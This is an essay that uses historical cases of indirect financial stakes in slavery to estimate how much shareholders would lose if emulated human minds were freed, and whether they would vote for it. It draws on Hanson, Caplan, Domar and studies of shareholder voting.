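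Claims were so complicated that the names on the published list of awards can mislead. Draper shows that Henry Phillpotts, a nineteenth-century Bishop of Exeter, claimed on behalf of the Earl of Dudley's estate as a trustee under the earl's will, but in 2006 the Church of England's General Synod was told that Phillpotts had owned slaves. In another case, the grandson of a governor of Tobago claimed for the family's slaves and got nothing, because mortgage holders and others had prior claims.

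Draper finds that some of the merchants had only a little of their wealth in slaves, but this was not true of the people in Britain who lived on income from slaves. Their stake could be very large, as two of Young's examples show.

Dorothy Little, a seventy-year-old widow living near Bristol, owned thirteen slaves in Jamaica but no land. For thirty years she had lived on the £80 a year that other people paid to hire the slaves. She received £298 in compensation, less than four years of that income, and expected it to bring her £12 a year, so abolition would cost her 85% of her income.

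Elizabeth Pinnock's late husband had left her £1,200 a year from his Jamaican estates, but she never received any of it. By the time of abolition the estates owed her £17,100. The commissioners awarded her most of the roughly £6,000 in compensation due for the estates' 322 slaves. Abolition probably helped her annuity more than anything before it had. Although her claim was enormous on paper, under the rule for one vote she gained from abolition and had almost no stake.

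Both women held slaves indirectly, but their interests were opposite. Each woman's interest depended on how much of her income came from slaves and whether she was actually receiving the money.

### What they did about it

Little, who read the Commons debates on the West Indies closely, wrote to the colonial secretary in September 1833 and petitioned the House of Lords. She complained that the government was taking her property by force and that no member of Parliament had mentioned people in her situation. Though she lived far from her slaves, she knew how they made her money. She worried that the commissioners would undervalue them because most were women. She said the women had been worth more to her than strong men because their children had more than doubled her holding.

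*Gender and absentee slave-ownership in late eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century Britain* (Young, 2017) describes Anna Eliza Elletson, who also took an interest and helped to manage a Jamaican plantation by writing regularly to her agents from a London townhouse. But Little left an unusual amount of evidence of political activity. For most claimants in Britain, we know what they owned and what they received, but not whether they petitioned, voted or cared.

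People who drew income from slavery indirectly were politically useful to its defenders even if they did nothing. In the 1820s, these defenders often pointed to the widows and orphans in almost every English parish who lived on money from the colonies. Some abolitionists accepted the point and called such people "unconscious stipendiaries" of a wicked system. Taking income from an elderly widow was politically harder than taking it from a planter who whipped slaves, so such widows strengthened the case for compensation whatever they thought of slavery.

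Lenders had organised much earlier. In April 1789, when the Commons was about to debate the slave trade, the West India lobby called a meeting of "Merchants, Mortgagees, Annuitants and other creditors" of the sugar colonies. Only 39 people came, but they agreed on a petition against abolishing the trade. 川分 (Kawawake, 2011) found a record of the meeting in the lobby's minutes and described it in *奴隷貿易廃止期のイギリス議会と西インド利害関係者*, a study of Parliament and the West India interest. Many of those present were planters and merchants who also attended the lobby's other meetings, so the meeting is poor evidence of what ordinary annuitants wanted.

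The same study identifies 122 members of Parliament who sat between 1788 and 1807 and had some West Indian interest, including creditors whom earlier historians had left out. It sorts them by what they did about the slave trade.

| Position on abolishing the slave trade | Members |
|---|---|
| Supported it | 11 |
| Opposed it, but accepted limits or a gradual end | 5 |
| Opposed it, and left the Commons by 1802 | 17 |
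| Opposed it later, but did not vote against the final bill | 12 |
| Voted in 1807 to reject or delay it | 9 |
| No known position, or too little evidence | 68 |

More than half therefore left no clear record of their position. Some may have missed votes by accident, but Kawawake suspects that many kept quiet because defending the trade had become embarrassing. William Beckford, one of the largest owners in Jamaica, opposed abolition but lived abroad and never voted on it.

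Among those who did take sides, the paid agents of the colonies and the old planter families fought abolition hardest. Members with large estates in England, titles or other businesses were more willing to give way. Charles Long came from a leading Jamaican family but supported abolition, perhaps because of his friendship with William Pitt, the prime minister, whom he had known since Cambridge.

The banker Alexander Baring was another of the eleven. He regularly attended the lobby's meetings, and his family later received compensation for slaves in Jamaica and British Guiana. He supported abolition of the trade throughout, but warned that it would hurt the many people of property who had lent money to the West Indies. He wanted Parliament to compensate the planters.

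The vote of 1807 is weaker evidence than it looks that diversified owners give way, because it took no slaves from anybody. Sugar was also so plentiful by then that many established planters did not want new colonies opened up. John William Ward, later Earl of Dudley, supported abolition of the slave trade as a young member of Parliament. He still owned slaves when he died in 1833, and his estate, whose trustees included Phillpotts, claimed about £12,700 for 655 of them.

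When the state offered compensation, slaveowners who had kept quiet during the abolition campaign came forward. Draper describes a "feeding frenzy" in which thousands of Britons asserted that they owned slaves. They may have been indifferent before, or may not have wanted their neighbours to know, but their silence did not mean that they were willing to lose the money.

### Shareholders in the slave trade

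Companies had spread the profits of slavery among investors long before this. The Royal African Company, chartered in 1672, had a legal monopoly of English trade with West Africa and carried about 150,000 people across the Atlantic over the next half-century. Its early shareholders included the Duke of York, later James II, and, for a few years, the philosopher John Locke.

Its investors showed they could act politically by petitioning Parliament for years to keep their monopoly. Independent merchants petitioned to end it. Parliament opened the trade in 1698 to anyone who paid a duty, and let the duty lapse in 1712. But the dispute was over who could sell slaves. Nobody asked the shareholders to accept an end to the slave trade itself, so we can't tell how many would have.

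The South Sea Company is closer to a modern fund, because its first shareholders had hardly chosen to invest in slaves. In 1711 the government owed about £9 million to sailors' creditors, suppliers and others, and it gave them shares in a new company instead of cash. The company then held the debt as a loan to the state at 6%. Two years later Britain won a contract to supply Spanish America with 4,800 slaves a year for thirty years, and gave the contract to the company.

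A person with £100 of stock was therefore due £6 a year from taxpayers before the company had sold any slaves. The company's slave trade added little to that, and war with Spain ended it in 1739. Most shareholders would hardly have noticed if Parliament had banned the trade. Organised opposition to the slave trade barely existed then, and these shareholders did nothing to create it, even though they had almost no stake in the trade.

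### The missionary society that owned a plantation

Christopher Codrington, a former governor of the Leeward Islands, died in 1710 and left two plantations in Barbados to the Society for the Propagation of the Gospel in Foreign Parts, the Church of England's missionary society. The Archbishop of Canterbury presided over it. In his will, Codrington asked the Society to build a college in Barbados and to keep at least 300 slaves on the plantations. For some years the managers branded slaves on the chest with the word "Society".

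Codrington's profits went to the college and the Society's work, not to any bishop, so the Society's members could have freed every slave without losing any of their own money. They also had more reason than most people to think about whether slavery was moral. If small personal stakes were enough to bring about emancipation, it should have been easier at Codrington than anywhere else in the Caribbean.

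But the Society kept its slaves for over 120 years. In 1783 Beilby Porteus, then Bishop of Chester, preached to its members about the condition of slaves in the colonies. He then proposed a plan for better treatment and religious teaching at Codrington, though not for freeing anyone. The Society considered the plan and rejected it.

One reason was that the members were looking after other people's money. A private owner could follow his conscience and give up his own property, but a trustee who gave up the Society's would break the terms of the gift and cut the funds for a cause he believed in. The Society also needed planters to let missionaries speak to their slaves, and freeing its own would have antagonised them. Both considerations discouraged the members from freeing the slaves, as a personal stake would have, even though none of them stood to lose anything himself.

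Public criticism had more effect. After abolitionists attacked the Society in the late 1820s, it began to talk about preparing its slaves for gradual freedom. It still owned 411 when Parliament abolished slavery, and it accepted £8,823 in compensation for them. Distance made these owners slow to act and somewhat defensive, and they improved only when outsiders embarrassed them.

### Louisiana's bonds

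In Louisiana, the law treated slaves like land, so a planter could mortgage them. From 1827 the state chartered several banks that turned these mortgages into bonds, which investors in London and Amsterdam could buy. The arrangement varied from bank to bank, but it worked roughly like this:

1. A planter mortgaged his land and slaves to the bank. In return he got shares in it, without paying for them in cash.
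2. The bank used the mortgages to back an issue of bonds. Louisiana guaranteed these or issued its own bonds on the bank's behalf.
3. A European firm sold the bonds to investors. Baring Brothers, the bank of Alexander Baring's family, handled some of the first.
4. The bank lent the proceeds to its planters. A shareholder could typically borrow up to half the value of his shares, and he might spend the money on more slaves.
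5. The slaves grew cotton or sugar. The planter sold it and paid interest to the bank, which paid a lower rate to the bondholders.

In an invented example, a planter pledges land worth $8,000 and slaves worth $12,000 to borrow $10,000 from a bank at 8%. He pays the bank $800 a year in interest. The bank pays 5%, or $500, to the holders of ten $1,000 bonds and keeps the other $300. A person in London who holds one bond receives $50 a year from the work of slaves he doesn't know.

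If the planter stopped paying, the bank could take the slaves and sell them. This happened often after the financial crash of 1837. JPMorgan Chase disclosed in 2005 that two of its Louisiana predecessors had accepted about 13,000 slaves as security between 1831 and 1865, and had come to own about 1,250 of them.

The bondholder's stake in slavery was much smaller than the planter's, and not only because he held less. The planter had to absorb losses first. If abolition wiped out the value of the slaves and nothing else changed, the loss to the lenders would be

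debt − value of the remaining property,

or nothing, if that figure was below zero. Here it is $10,000 − $8,000 = $2,000, which comes to $200 for each bond. The planter would lose the other $10,000, everything he had. If he had borrowed $8,000 or less, the bondholders would have been safe even without the state's guarantee. With it, they would lose only if Louisiana failed to pay too.

In reality, land prices would probably have fallen too. The guarantee was also worth less than it looked, because Louisiana stopped paying interest for a time in the 1840s. Even so, abolition could ruin a borrower without ruining the lender.

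Europeans had no vote in Louisiana. It is much easier to find out which firms sold the bonds than who bought them or what the buyers thought of slavery. Some Britons must have bought them while Parliament was freeing slaves in the colonies. This was not necessarily hypocrisy, since an investor may have seen only a bond with a state's name on it.

Despite their distance, British bondholders got involved in American politics when their interest payments stopped. After several states defaulted in the early 1840s, Barings secretly paid for a campaign to persuade Maryland voters to resume payment. Nobody seems to have tested whether investors would have fought as hard over slavery itself.

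### The gold mine at Morro Velho

The St John d'El Rey Mining Company, founded in London in 1830, ran a gold mine at Morro Velho in Minas Gerais. Its shareholders lived under a government that spent heavily on stopping the slave trade, but the mine used more than a thousand slaves at its height. An act of 1843 prohibited British subjects from buying slaves abroad but not from hiring them, and the company hired most of its workers from Brazilian owners.

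In 1845 the company took on 385 slaves from another British mining company, under terms that required it to free them after fourteen years. When the term ended in 1859, it kept them working instead, and they were still there twenty years later.

The shareholders could have known that their company used slaves, because its annual reports discussed them. The broken agreement was much harder to notice. An investor in London would have had to know about a contract from 1845, remember the date and ask what had happened to the people named in it. Each shareholder would have gained nothing by asking, and would have lost only a small part of his dividend if the company had kept the agreement. The directors and managers, who knew about it, had strong reasons not to mention it.

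Joaquim Nabuco exposed the company in 1879. British abolitionists also took up the case, and the company defended itself in the Brazilian courts and lost. By then fewer than half of the 385 slaves were alive to be freed. It is unknown whether any shareholder had objected in the meantime, but Nabuco, the Brazilian politician who forced the issue, owned no shares.

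## What freedom for emulated workers would cost their owners

People with shares in emulated workers might know as little about them as the Morro Velho shareholders knew about the mine's slaves. The shareholders' losses if emulated workers were freed would depend mostly on how much a free emulation could earn. Robin Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* (2016) that it would earn very little.

### Hanson's economy of copies

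In Hanson's scenario, a company can train one emulation for a job and then copy it as often as it likes. If emulated lawyers earn more than they cost to run, someone makes more of them, and this goes on until another copy no longer pays. Hanson described the resulting wage in an interview before the book came out, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*:

wage = running cost + training cost / number of copies + entry payoff.

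The entry payoff is the amount needed to get copies of at least two productive people to compete for the same kind of job. The cost of training adds very little to wages, since a $1 million course shared among a billion copies adds a tenth of a cent to each wage.

It is less clear how close wages would get to running cost. In his summary of the book, Hanson puts almost all wages within about a factor of four of it. In the review *The Age of Em* (2016), Bayesian Investor asks whether he means 1% above subsistence or 50%. A commenter under the review, apparently Hanson, guesses that 10% is typical.

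No human could live on such a wage. Humans would live on investments instead, and they would start out owning everything. Hanson thinks the economy might double every month, so humans' total wealth would rise quickly even as their share of the world's wealth fell. People without assets would depend on charity.

### Hanson and Caplan on slavery

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, criticized the book on the economics website Econlib in June 2016. He thought humans in this economy would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", but he couldn't see why they would treat emulations as free workers. He argued that employers would copy humble, obedient workaholics and could threaten them with pain.

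The next month Caplan explained why he expected a large majority of emulations to be "effectively slaves". Most people would not see them as human, so they wouldn't count as human under the law either. Humans would choose whom to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Owners would also know exactly how much work to demand. A planter who set a very high quota might punish slaves who were already doing their best, but the owner of an emulation could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieved, and hold every other copy to that standard. Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so this future doesn't trouble him.

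Hanson answered that he had never ruled out slavery but had seen no good reason to expect it for most emulations. His Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Slavery* surveys how owners controlled slaves in the past. They relied on pain mainly for simple work, such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. Slaves in complex jobs, where motivation mattered more, had more discretion and could often keep part of what they earned. Hanson expects most emulations to do complex work. He thinks an employer could get much the same result by lending a free emulation money and collecting the debt.

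Caplan replied that research on motivation mostly studies workers who can quit. His main counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did very complex work quickly in fear of their lives (Econlib, 2016). That is only one case, and both men agree that Soviet and Nazi forced labour was usually unproductive. Caplan argues that this was because the camps existed to crush enemies, not to produce goods.

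In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey argued that owners would find it hard to supervise emulated workers. Hanson expects typical emulations to run about a thousand times faster than humans, so if an owner checked on them once a day, about three years would pass for them between checks. The owner could appoint emulations as overseers, but McCluskey thought they would sympathise with the workers.

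Hanson also argued that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first volunteers would agree only if they expected decent treatment. This protection is weak because the volunteers could not enforce the bargain afterwards if the law treated them as property. Hanson concedes that where slavery is legal, a single enslaved emulation could supply the copies for a whole industry.

Caplan may well be right about what owners could get away with, but an older argument supports Hanson on the separate question of how much they would lose from abolition.

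### Why owning people stops paying when wages are low

In *The Causes of Slavery*, the economist Evsey Domar (1969) tried to explain why Russian peasants, free before 1550, were serfs a hundred years later. Russia had conquered so much land that workers were scarce. Landowners had to bid against each other for peasants, which pushed wages up until almost nothing remained as rent. Once the state stopped peasants from moving, a landowner could keep most of what they produced above subsistence.

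Domar's rule compares an owned worker with a free one whom the owner could hire for the same job. What the owner loses each year by freeing a worker is

(free wage − upkeep) − (free worker's output − owned worker's output).

The price of a slave is roughly the present value of everything the slave will add to output, minus upkeep, which includes the cost of supervision. If this value is negative, the owner gains by freeing the slave.

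Domar then considers a country so crowded that wages have fallen to subsistence. A free worker there costs hardly more than a slave and is probably less trouble, so owning people "becomes pointless" and landowners live on rent. Caplan argues on Econlib that slaves earn their owners much more than free workers would earn their employers, because free workers can threaten to quit. That threat gains little for a worker whose next employer will also pay only subsistence.

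The historical evidence for Domar's argument is mixed. Serfdom declined in western Europe as population grew before 1300, as his argument predicts. But it did not return to England after the Black Death made workers scarce again, and Domar admits that his hypothesis does little to explain this. He also accepts that slavery may continue after it stops being profitable, because owners value the prestige or find slaves more reliable.

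### An owner's loss in numbers

Suppose an emulation costs $1,000 a year to run, its work brings in $1,500 a year, and it will work for twenty years before younger copies outdo it. (These numbers are illustrative and are not Hanson's or Domar's.) Its owner makes $500 a year, and twenty years of that profit is worth $4,257 today at a discount rate of 10%.

Now the law lets emulations quit and keep their wages. Plenty of them are willing to copy themselves to fill any vacancy, so the wage falls to $1,010. The former owner hires one at that wage and makes $490. He has lost $10 a year, or $85 in present value, which is his stake under the rule for one vote. The $490 he still makes comes from his firm's patents, machinery and customers rather than from owning the worker.

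Because the extra wages are so small, productivity matters more to the owner. If free emulations do just 1% more work, the former owner gains $15 in output for $10 in extra wages and is better off. But if terror gets 20% more work out of a worker, as Caplan might expect, abolition costs the owner $310 a year, or $2,639 in present value.

So far, freedom has meant only the right to quit and to keep one's pay. The table adds rights one at a time, assuming that free and owned emulations are equally productive.

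| What freedom includes | Wage | Owner's loss per year of work | Loss in present value | Share of the $4,257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting and keeping wages | $1,010 | $10 | $85 | 2% |
| Also consent to copying | $1,100 | $100 | $851 | 20% |
| Also a minimum wage | $1,400 | $400 | $3,405 | 80% |
| Also $1,000 a year from the owner to keep running after the job ends | $1,400 | $400 | $4,892 | 115% |

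The cost of consent is the hardest to guess. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson assumes that enough emulations agree to be copied and that they have not organised to limit competition among themselves. If a few capable people agree to unlimited copying, everyone else's refusal hardly affects the wage. But Hanson also expects copies of the same person to form clans that negotiate together, and a clan with few rivals could hold out for more than $1,100.

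A minimum wage costs owners much more, and some would evade it. Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* warns that the further wages rise above running cost, the more tempting it becomes to keep slaves on hidden computers. In the post's example, the minimum wage raises the yearly profit from a hidden slave from $100 to $400. Hanson would prefer to let wages fall until there is little to gain from enslaving anyone, which would protect emulations from kidnappers but leave them poor.

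With the last right in the table, the worker becomes a liability. The owner makes $100 a year for twenty years, then pays running costs forever. In present value, he gains $851 and pays $1,486. That assumes the retired emulation runs at full speed. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) explains how savings could fund a much slower retirement. If a year at normal speed costs $100, a year at one-thousandth of that speed costs 10 cents, which $10 in savings earns at 1% interest. The emulation would experience about a week every twenty years. At that speed, the owner's bill in the table would fall from $1,486 to $1.49.

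Slowing down would not make the right cheap for every kind of worker. Hanson expects most emulations to be short-lived copies that work for a few hours and then end, which avoids the cost of running them while they rest. In this example, eight hours of running costs 91 cents. If each day's copy then had a right to continue, even at one-thousandth speed, the employer would owe another $10 in present value for each one. It would be cheaper to run one worker all day, including while it rests, at up to three times the cost of short-lived copies without the right. The employer could avoid this extra cost if copies were allowed to waive the right before they started work, but many would probably have no job unless they waived it.

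### Owning the mind and owning the machine

The computer an emulation runs on may belong to someone who doesn't own the emulation. Hanson estimates that emulations would spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling, so about $500 of the $1,000 running cost would go to the hardware owner. Under slavery, the emulation's owner pays this rent. A freed emulation would pay it instead, so the hardware owner would lose nothing if emulations gained only the right to quit and keep their wages.

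An investor who owns only the mind, by contrast, rents the hardware, hires the emulation out for $1,010 and makes $10 a year. Abolition would take all $10. He would have a small reason to object, since the whole asset is worth $85. If a fund owned the mind, the hardware and the firm, its yearly receipts would fall from $1,000 to $990.

A freed emulation would be in a similar position to the serfs whom Alexander I freed in the Baltic provinces, whose landlords kept all the land. A hardware owner could switch off a tenant who fell behind on rent, and a tenant with $10 a year to spare would easily fall behind. Legal freedom would mean little without some protection against this, but that protection would cost hardware owners money, so they too would have a stake in the law.

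Emulations could escape the rent by buying hardware. At 10% interest, a machine that earns $500 a year is worth $5,000, ignoring wear. An emulation that saved $10 a year at the same rate would need 42 years to buy one, more than twice its working life. With the minimum wage, it could save $400 a year and buy the machine in nine years.

Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whether emulations would accumulate property. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects the share of income that humans control to fall slowly, while Caplan says humans will keep all the wealth because emulations will own nothing. Owners who want to stay in charge might therefore resist a minimum wage both for its yearly cost and because it could let emulations accumulate property.

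### The loss compared with human wealth

Suppose a trillion emulations work on these terms and ten billion humans own everything. At $500 for each emulation, humans receive $500 trillion a year, or $50,000 each. The right to quit would cost the average person $1,000 a year, consent to copying would bring that to $10,000, and the minimum wage would bring it to $40,000. (These sums leave out any profit from renting out hardware and selling power, so they overstate the share of income that humans would lose.)

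Growth could soon make up the smaller losses. If human income doubled every month, people would recover from a 2% loss in less than a day and from an 80% loss in about ten weeks. Southern slaveholders, with much of their wealth in slaves, could not expect to recover so quickly. Caplan doubts that emulations would even double the world's normal growth rate. At 6% a year, recovering from the 2% loss would take about four months, and from the 80% loss about 28 years. Recovery could take longer still if a minimum wage slowed growth by discouraging copying.

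### What would make freedom expensive

The $85 figure depends on a free wage only 1% above running cost, but Hanson's factor of four allows for a much higher wage. If a free emulation that cost $1,000 a year to run could earn $4,000, its owner would lose $3,000 a year by freeing it, 300 times as much as in the example. Slavery would then be very profitable, as it was for Domar's landowners when peasants were scarce. "Near subsistence" is too vague for us to predict whether owners would fight abolition.

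The low wage also depends on competition between minds. Suppose one company owns the only copies of a surgeon whose work is worth $500 a year more than any rival's. The company keeps that $500 as long as it owns the copies. If they were freed, they could bargain together and take most of it.

The discount rate matters less. If the economy doubled every month, interest rates would be far above 10%, which would reduce the value of owned minds, firms and hardware alike. The loss from a lower or higher wage would stay the same share of the owner's wealth, but the present cost of supporting retired emulations would nearly disappear.

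Hanson also assumed that ordinary AI would still be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. He told io9 that at the pace researchers had reported to him, AI would need two to four centuries to match humans at most tasks. Progress since then has been much faster. If software could do an emulation's job for $600 a year, nobody would pay the emulation enough to cover its $1,000 running cost. Its owner would lose nothing by freeing it, but having to keep it running at full speed would cost him $10,000 in present value.

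## Whether people with shares in emulated labor would vote to free it

Even a small loss from abolition could decide a vote if every voter shared it. Hardly any British voter owned slaves in 1833. But if every voter's pension fund held shares in companies that owned emulations, there would be no disinterested majority, because freeing the emulations would reduce everyone's pension.

This worry assumes that nearly everyone would own some emulated labour, and that even a small holding would affect how people voted.

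### Who owns shares today

The United States is a good place to check the first assumption, because so many Americans save for retirement through the stock market. In 2025, 56% of American families owned shares, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, and those families' median holding was $77,400. These figures come from ConsumerAffairs' *Incomes are up, but debt payments are squeezing more households*, which summarises the survey behind the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). Only 19% of families owned shares directly (Beren, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, 2026).

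So 44% of families have no shares at all. (The figure for voters is probably lower, since richer and older people vote more.)

Most people who do own shares own few of them. The richest tenth of households owned about 87% of household stock wealth at the end of 2025 (Axios, *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*, 2026). Among shareholding families in the poorer half of the country, the median holding was $12,600 in 2022 (Beren, *58% of Americans Own Stocks*, 2026).

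Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to free emulations worth 1,000 in total, and ownership of the emulations is distributed among them as share ownership is among Americans. The ten richest own 87 each, another 46 own the remaining 130, or about 2.8 each, and 44 own nothing. The table compares this with other distributions.

| Ownership among 100 deciders | Stakes | Votes to free, conviction 1 | Conviction 5 | Conviction 15 |
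|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone owns the same amount | 100 with 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| As in the US, richest ten own 87% | 44 with 0, 46 with 2.8, 10 with 87 | 44 | 90 | 90 |
| As in the US, but richest ten own 75% | 44 with 0, 46 with 5.4, 10 with 75 | 44 | 44 | 90 |
| Everyone owns some, richest ten own 87% | 90 with 1.4, 10 with 87 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

If conviction is 5, the emulations do much better when a few rich people own most of them than when everyone owns the same amount. Abolition is still possible when everyone owns shares, as long as most people's holdings are tiny, as in the last row.

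The third row uses a lower figure because 87% may be too high for this purpose. The Federal Reserve counts workplace pension accounts separately from shares, and those accounts are probably less concentrated. They are still top-heavy, with households between the 99th and 99.9th wealth percentiles holding 10.6% of them in early 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th*, 2026). Cutting the richest ten's share from 87% to 75% loses 46 votes if conviction is 5.

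Traditional pensions are more equally distributed. The richest 0.1% held only 1.6% of them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). Retirees are also promised a fixed income, so the employer or the state would absorb any losses first, as Louisiana's planters did for their bondholders. A retired teacher with a traditional pension might have almost no stake in the emulations that helped pay for it.

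A small shareholder's loss would depend on which rights the emulations got. In the earlier example, the right to quit cost owners 2% of a worker's value, and adding consent to copying and a minimum wage raised the loss to 80%. If a company's whole value came from the emulations it owned, the median American shareholder would lose about $1,550 in the first case and $61,900 in the second. The larger loss would hurt even a family earning wages, and in Hanson's economy, where humans live on their investments, the shares might be all the family had.

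### How owning shares has changed votes

It isn't obvious that people with small holdings vote to protect them. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) tested how small holdings affect ordinary voters by giving assets to some of them. They recruited 1,345 Jewish Israelis before the March 2015 election and randomly assigned 1,036 of them to receive financial assets worth $50 or $100. Most got Israeli or Palestinian shares or index funds, and the rest got vouchers to invest. The other 309 were the control group.

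For up to seven weeks, participants could trade a tenth of their holding each week, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision. Jha and Shayo asked about politics in separate surveys so that participants would not connect the questions with the trading. When asked what researchers could learn from the study, only one participant mentioned the elections.

In the group assigned assets, 30.9% voted for parties that favoured restarting peace talks, compared with 24.8% of the control group. The parties most sceptical of talks were supported by 31.2% of the group assigned assets and 35.8% of the control group, though this difference is less certain. Nearly a fifth of those offered assets never took them up, so the effect on people who traded was probably larger.

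Jha and Shayo conclude that trading made people more aware of what conflict costs the economy as a whole. These voters might instead have been protecting their investments, since peace moves tend to raise share prices. But a third of the people assigned assets had to cash out before election day, and their votes shifted at least as much as the others'. An endowment of $50 also had almost as much effect as one of $100.

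This is only partly encouraging for emulations. It suggests that small shareholders look beyond their own portfolios, but also that owning shares leads them to judge a policy by its effect on the economy. Peace was good for the market, whereas a minimum wage for emulations would cut profits at every company that owned them. A saver who followed share prices might decide that the minimum wage was bad for the country, and that belief could affect her vote even if her own loss was trivial. The Israelis who received assets also moved slightly to the right, if at all, on redistribution and government intervention in markets.

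Lawmakers have larger holdings, and their votes are on record. Peterson and Grose (2020), in *The Private Interests of Public Officials*, coded more than 100,000 assets from US House members' disclosure forms and compared them with five votes on financial deregulation and bailouts between 1999 and 2008. They estimated how much more likely members with unusually large holdings in the affected companies were to vote for a bill than members with none.

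| Vote | Estimated difference |
|---|---|
| Letting banks and insurers merge, 1999 | 1.1 points |
| Deregulating derivatives, 2000 | No clear effect |
| Bank bailout, both votes in 2008 | 5 points each |
| Car industry bailout, 2008 | 8 points |

Some of these estimates are statistically weak, and Peterson and Grose describe them only as associations. A member who thinks banks are vital to the economy may both buy bank shares and vote to rescue banks.

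Tahoun and van Lent (2016), in *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and the Stabilization of Financial Markets*, tried to separate the effects of wealth and belief on the bank bailout votes. Members who had sold their shares in financial firms before the crisis presumably had the same beliefs as those who still held some, but their past ownership had no effect on their votes. The 2008 returns on spouses' pension plans, which members could not control, did predict how members voted. This is probably the closest evidence we have on lawmakers whose households own emulations through a pension, and it suggests that they would consider what they stood to lose if the emulations were freed.

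Elections limited this effect, since personal wealth predicted votes more strongly among members who faced no challenger for re-election. Peterson and Grose also expect self-interest to matter more on complicated bills, which voters find hard to follow. Voters could easily understand a bill to free emulations, but not rules about consent to copying or the speed of retirement, and those rules would determine most of the cost.

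### How much a small holder would have to care

The economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales are more hopeful about small holders. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), they consider a company that can stop doing harm at some cost to its profits, and ask how its shareholders would vote. Each shareholder gives some weight to other people's welfare, which may be very small. If we call this weight λ, then a shareholder who imagines casting the deciding vote supports the change when

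λ × (benefit to those harmed − loss to other owners) > own loss.

The bracket covers everyone else the decision affects, while the right-hand side is one person's small part of the cost. So if ownership is widely spread, even a slight concern for others is enough for an owner to vote for the change, provided it does more good than harm overall.

In the earlier world of a trillion emulations and ten billion humans, suppose the humans own equal shares. The right to quit costs owners $10 a year for each emulation, or $1,000 for each human. Suppose the right is worth $50 a year to each emulation, including the extra $10 in wages. Emulations then gain $50 trillion a year and owners lose $10 trillion, so a voter weighs $1,000 of her own money against λ × $40 trillion, where λ is how much she cares about others relative to herself. She votes yes if λ is more than one forty-billionth.

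That number is very small, but it assumes that she counts an emulation's welfare the same as a human's. If she counts it at less than a fifth, the $50 benefit is worth less to her than the $10 that other humans lose, and no amount of general kindness will win her vote. To support a minimum wage that costs owners $400 and is worth $440 to the emulation, she would have to count its welfare at more than nine-tenths of a human's. These thresholds would be lower if she thought a dollar mattered more to a poor emulation than to a comfortable human.

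On this argument, the outcome depends on whether people think emulations' interests count. Caplan expected that most people would not. There are no polls of voters who live alongside emulations, but there are surveys about AI systems with feelings. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2025) reports that 38% of American adults in 2023 supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported banning sentient AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) found more support than opposition for protecting the welfare of such systems, but much less support than for protecting animals or the environment.

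An emulation of a human brain might get more sympathy than an AI system, since it would remember a childhood and might have living relatives. But people give up nothing by supporting rights in a survey, so their answers are weak evidence of conviction.

There is better evidence that some savers will accept a cost. In *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments* (2021), Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets describe a Dutch pension fund that gave its members a real vote on whether to press companies harder on social and environmental goals. About two-thirds of those who took part were in favour, and most of them did not support it simply because they expected higher returns. The likely cost was small, though, and members who cared about the issue may have been more likely to respond.

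People also tend not to add up benefits as the formula requires. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If voters think about emulations this way, there will be a roughly fixed limit on what they will pay to free them, whether there are a million or a trillion. British voters seem to have had such a limit, since they kept paying for the naval patrols but stopped paying extra for sugar. If voters have a limit like this, the table of 100 deciders is a better guide than the formula, and the size of each stake matters again.

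### The people who might support freedom

*People without shares* have the most obvious reason to vote for abolition, because it would take no property from them. They would be 44 of every 100 voters if ownership were spread as American share ownership is today. But if emulations had taken most paid work, these people would probably live on state benefits that taxes on the owners would have to fund.

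If the state took a fifth of the $500 that each emulation earns its owner and divided the money equally among humans, each person would get $10,000 a year. The right to quit would reduce this to $9,800, but a minimum wage would reduce it to $2,000. Someone who owned nothing and had no other income would then have as much reason to oppose the minimum wage as many shareholders would. People without shares might also prefer to demand some. Distributing shares more widely would be fairer among humans, but it would leave fewer voters without a financial stake in emulated labor.

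*Small holders with convictions* decide the result in most rows of the table. They resemble the Quakers of 1776, who gave up valuable property, except that most would have less at stake. But they might never find out what they owned. The Morro Velho shareholders lost track of 385 people for twenty years, and a pension saver with a fraction of a cent in each of a billion workers would have even less reason to investigate. The ten largest holders, with 87 each at stake, would know what they owned and could pay for a campaign to keep it.

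Small shareholders who did find out might sell their shares. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales argue that selling does less good than voting if most investors care about the harm, because less scrupulous buyers take over the shares. Selling would free no emulations, and the seller would lose her vote in the company. But she could still vote as a citizen, and would no longer have a stake in the company when she did.

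*Workers whom emulations undercut* would have a motive similar to that of the northern farmers who wanted slavery kept out of the territories. They might be numerous and angry, but freeing emulations would barely help them. An emulation that costs $1,000 a year to run will undercut a human whether it earns $1,000 as property or $1,010 as a free worker. Even at a minimum wage of $1,400, no human could compete. A ban or very high tax on emulations would help these workers more.

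Human workers would also lose what power they have once employers no longer needed them. When human wages were too low to live on, they would either own no shares or be shareholders living on what the emulations earned.

People who have been scanned, and their families, would have the strongest feelings. A daughter who believed that a company owned her father would value his freedom without needing an economic argument for it. Overcoming Bias describes the first volunteers as high earners at the peak of their careers, so their relatives would probably include people with money and influence.

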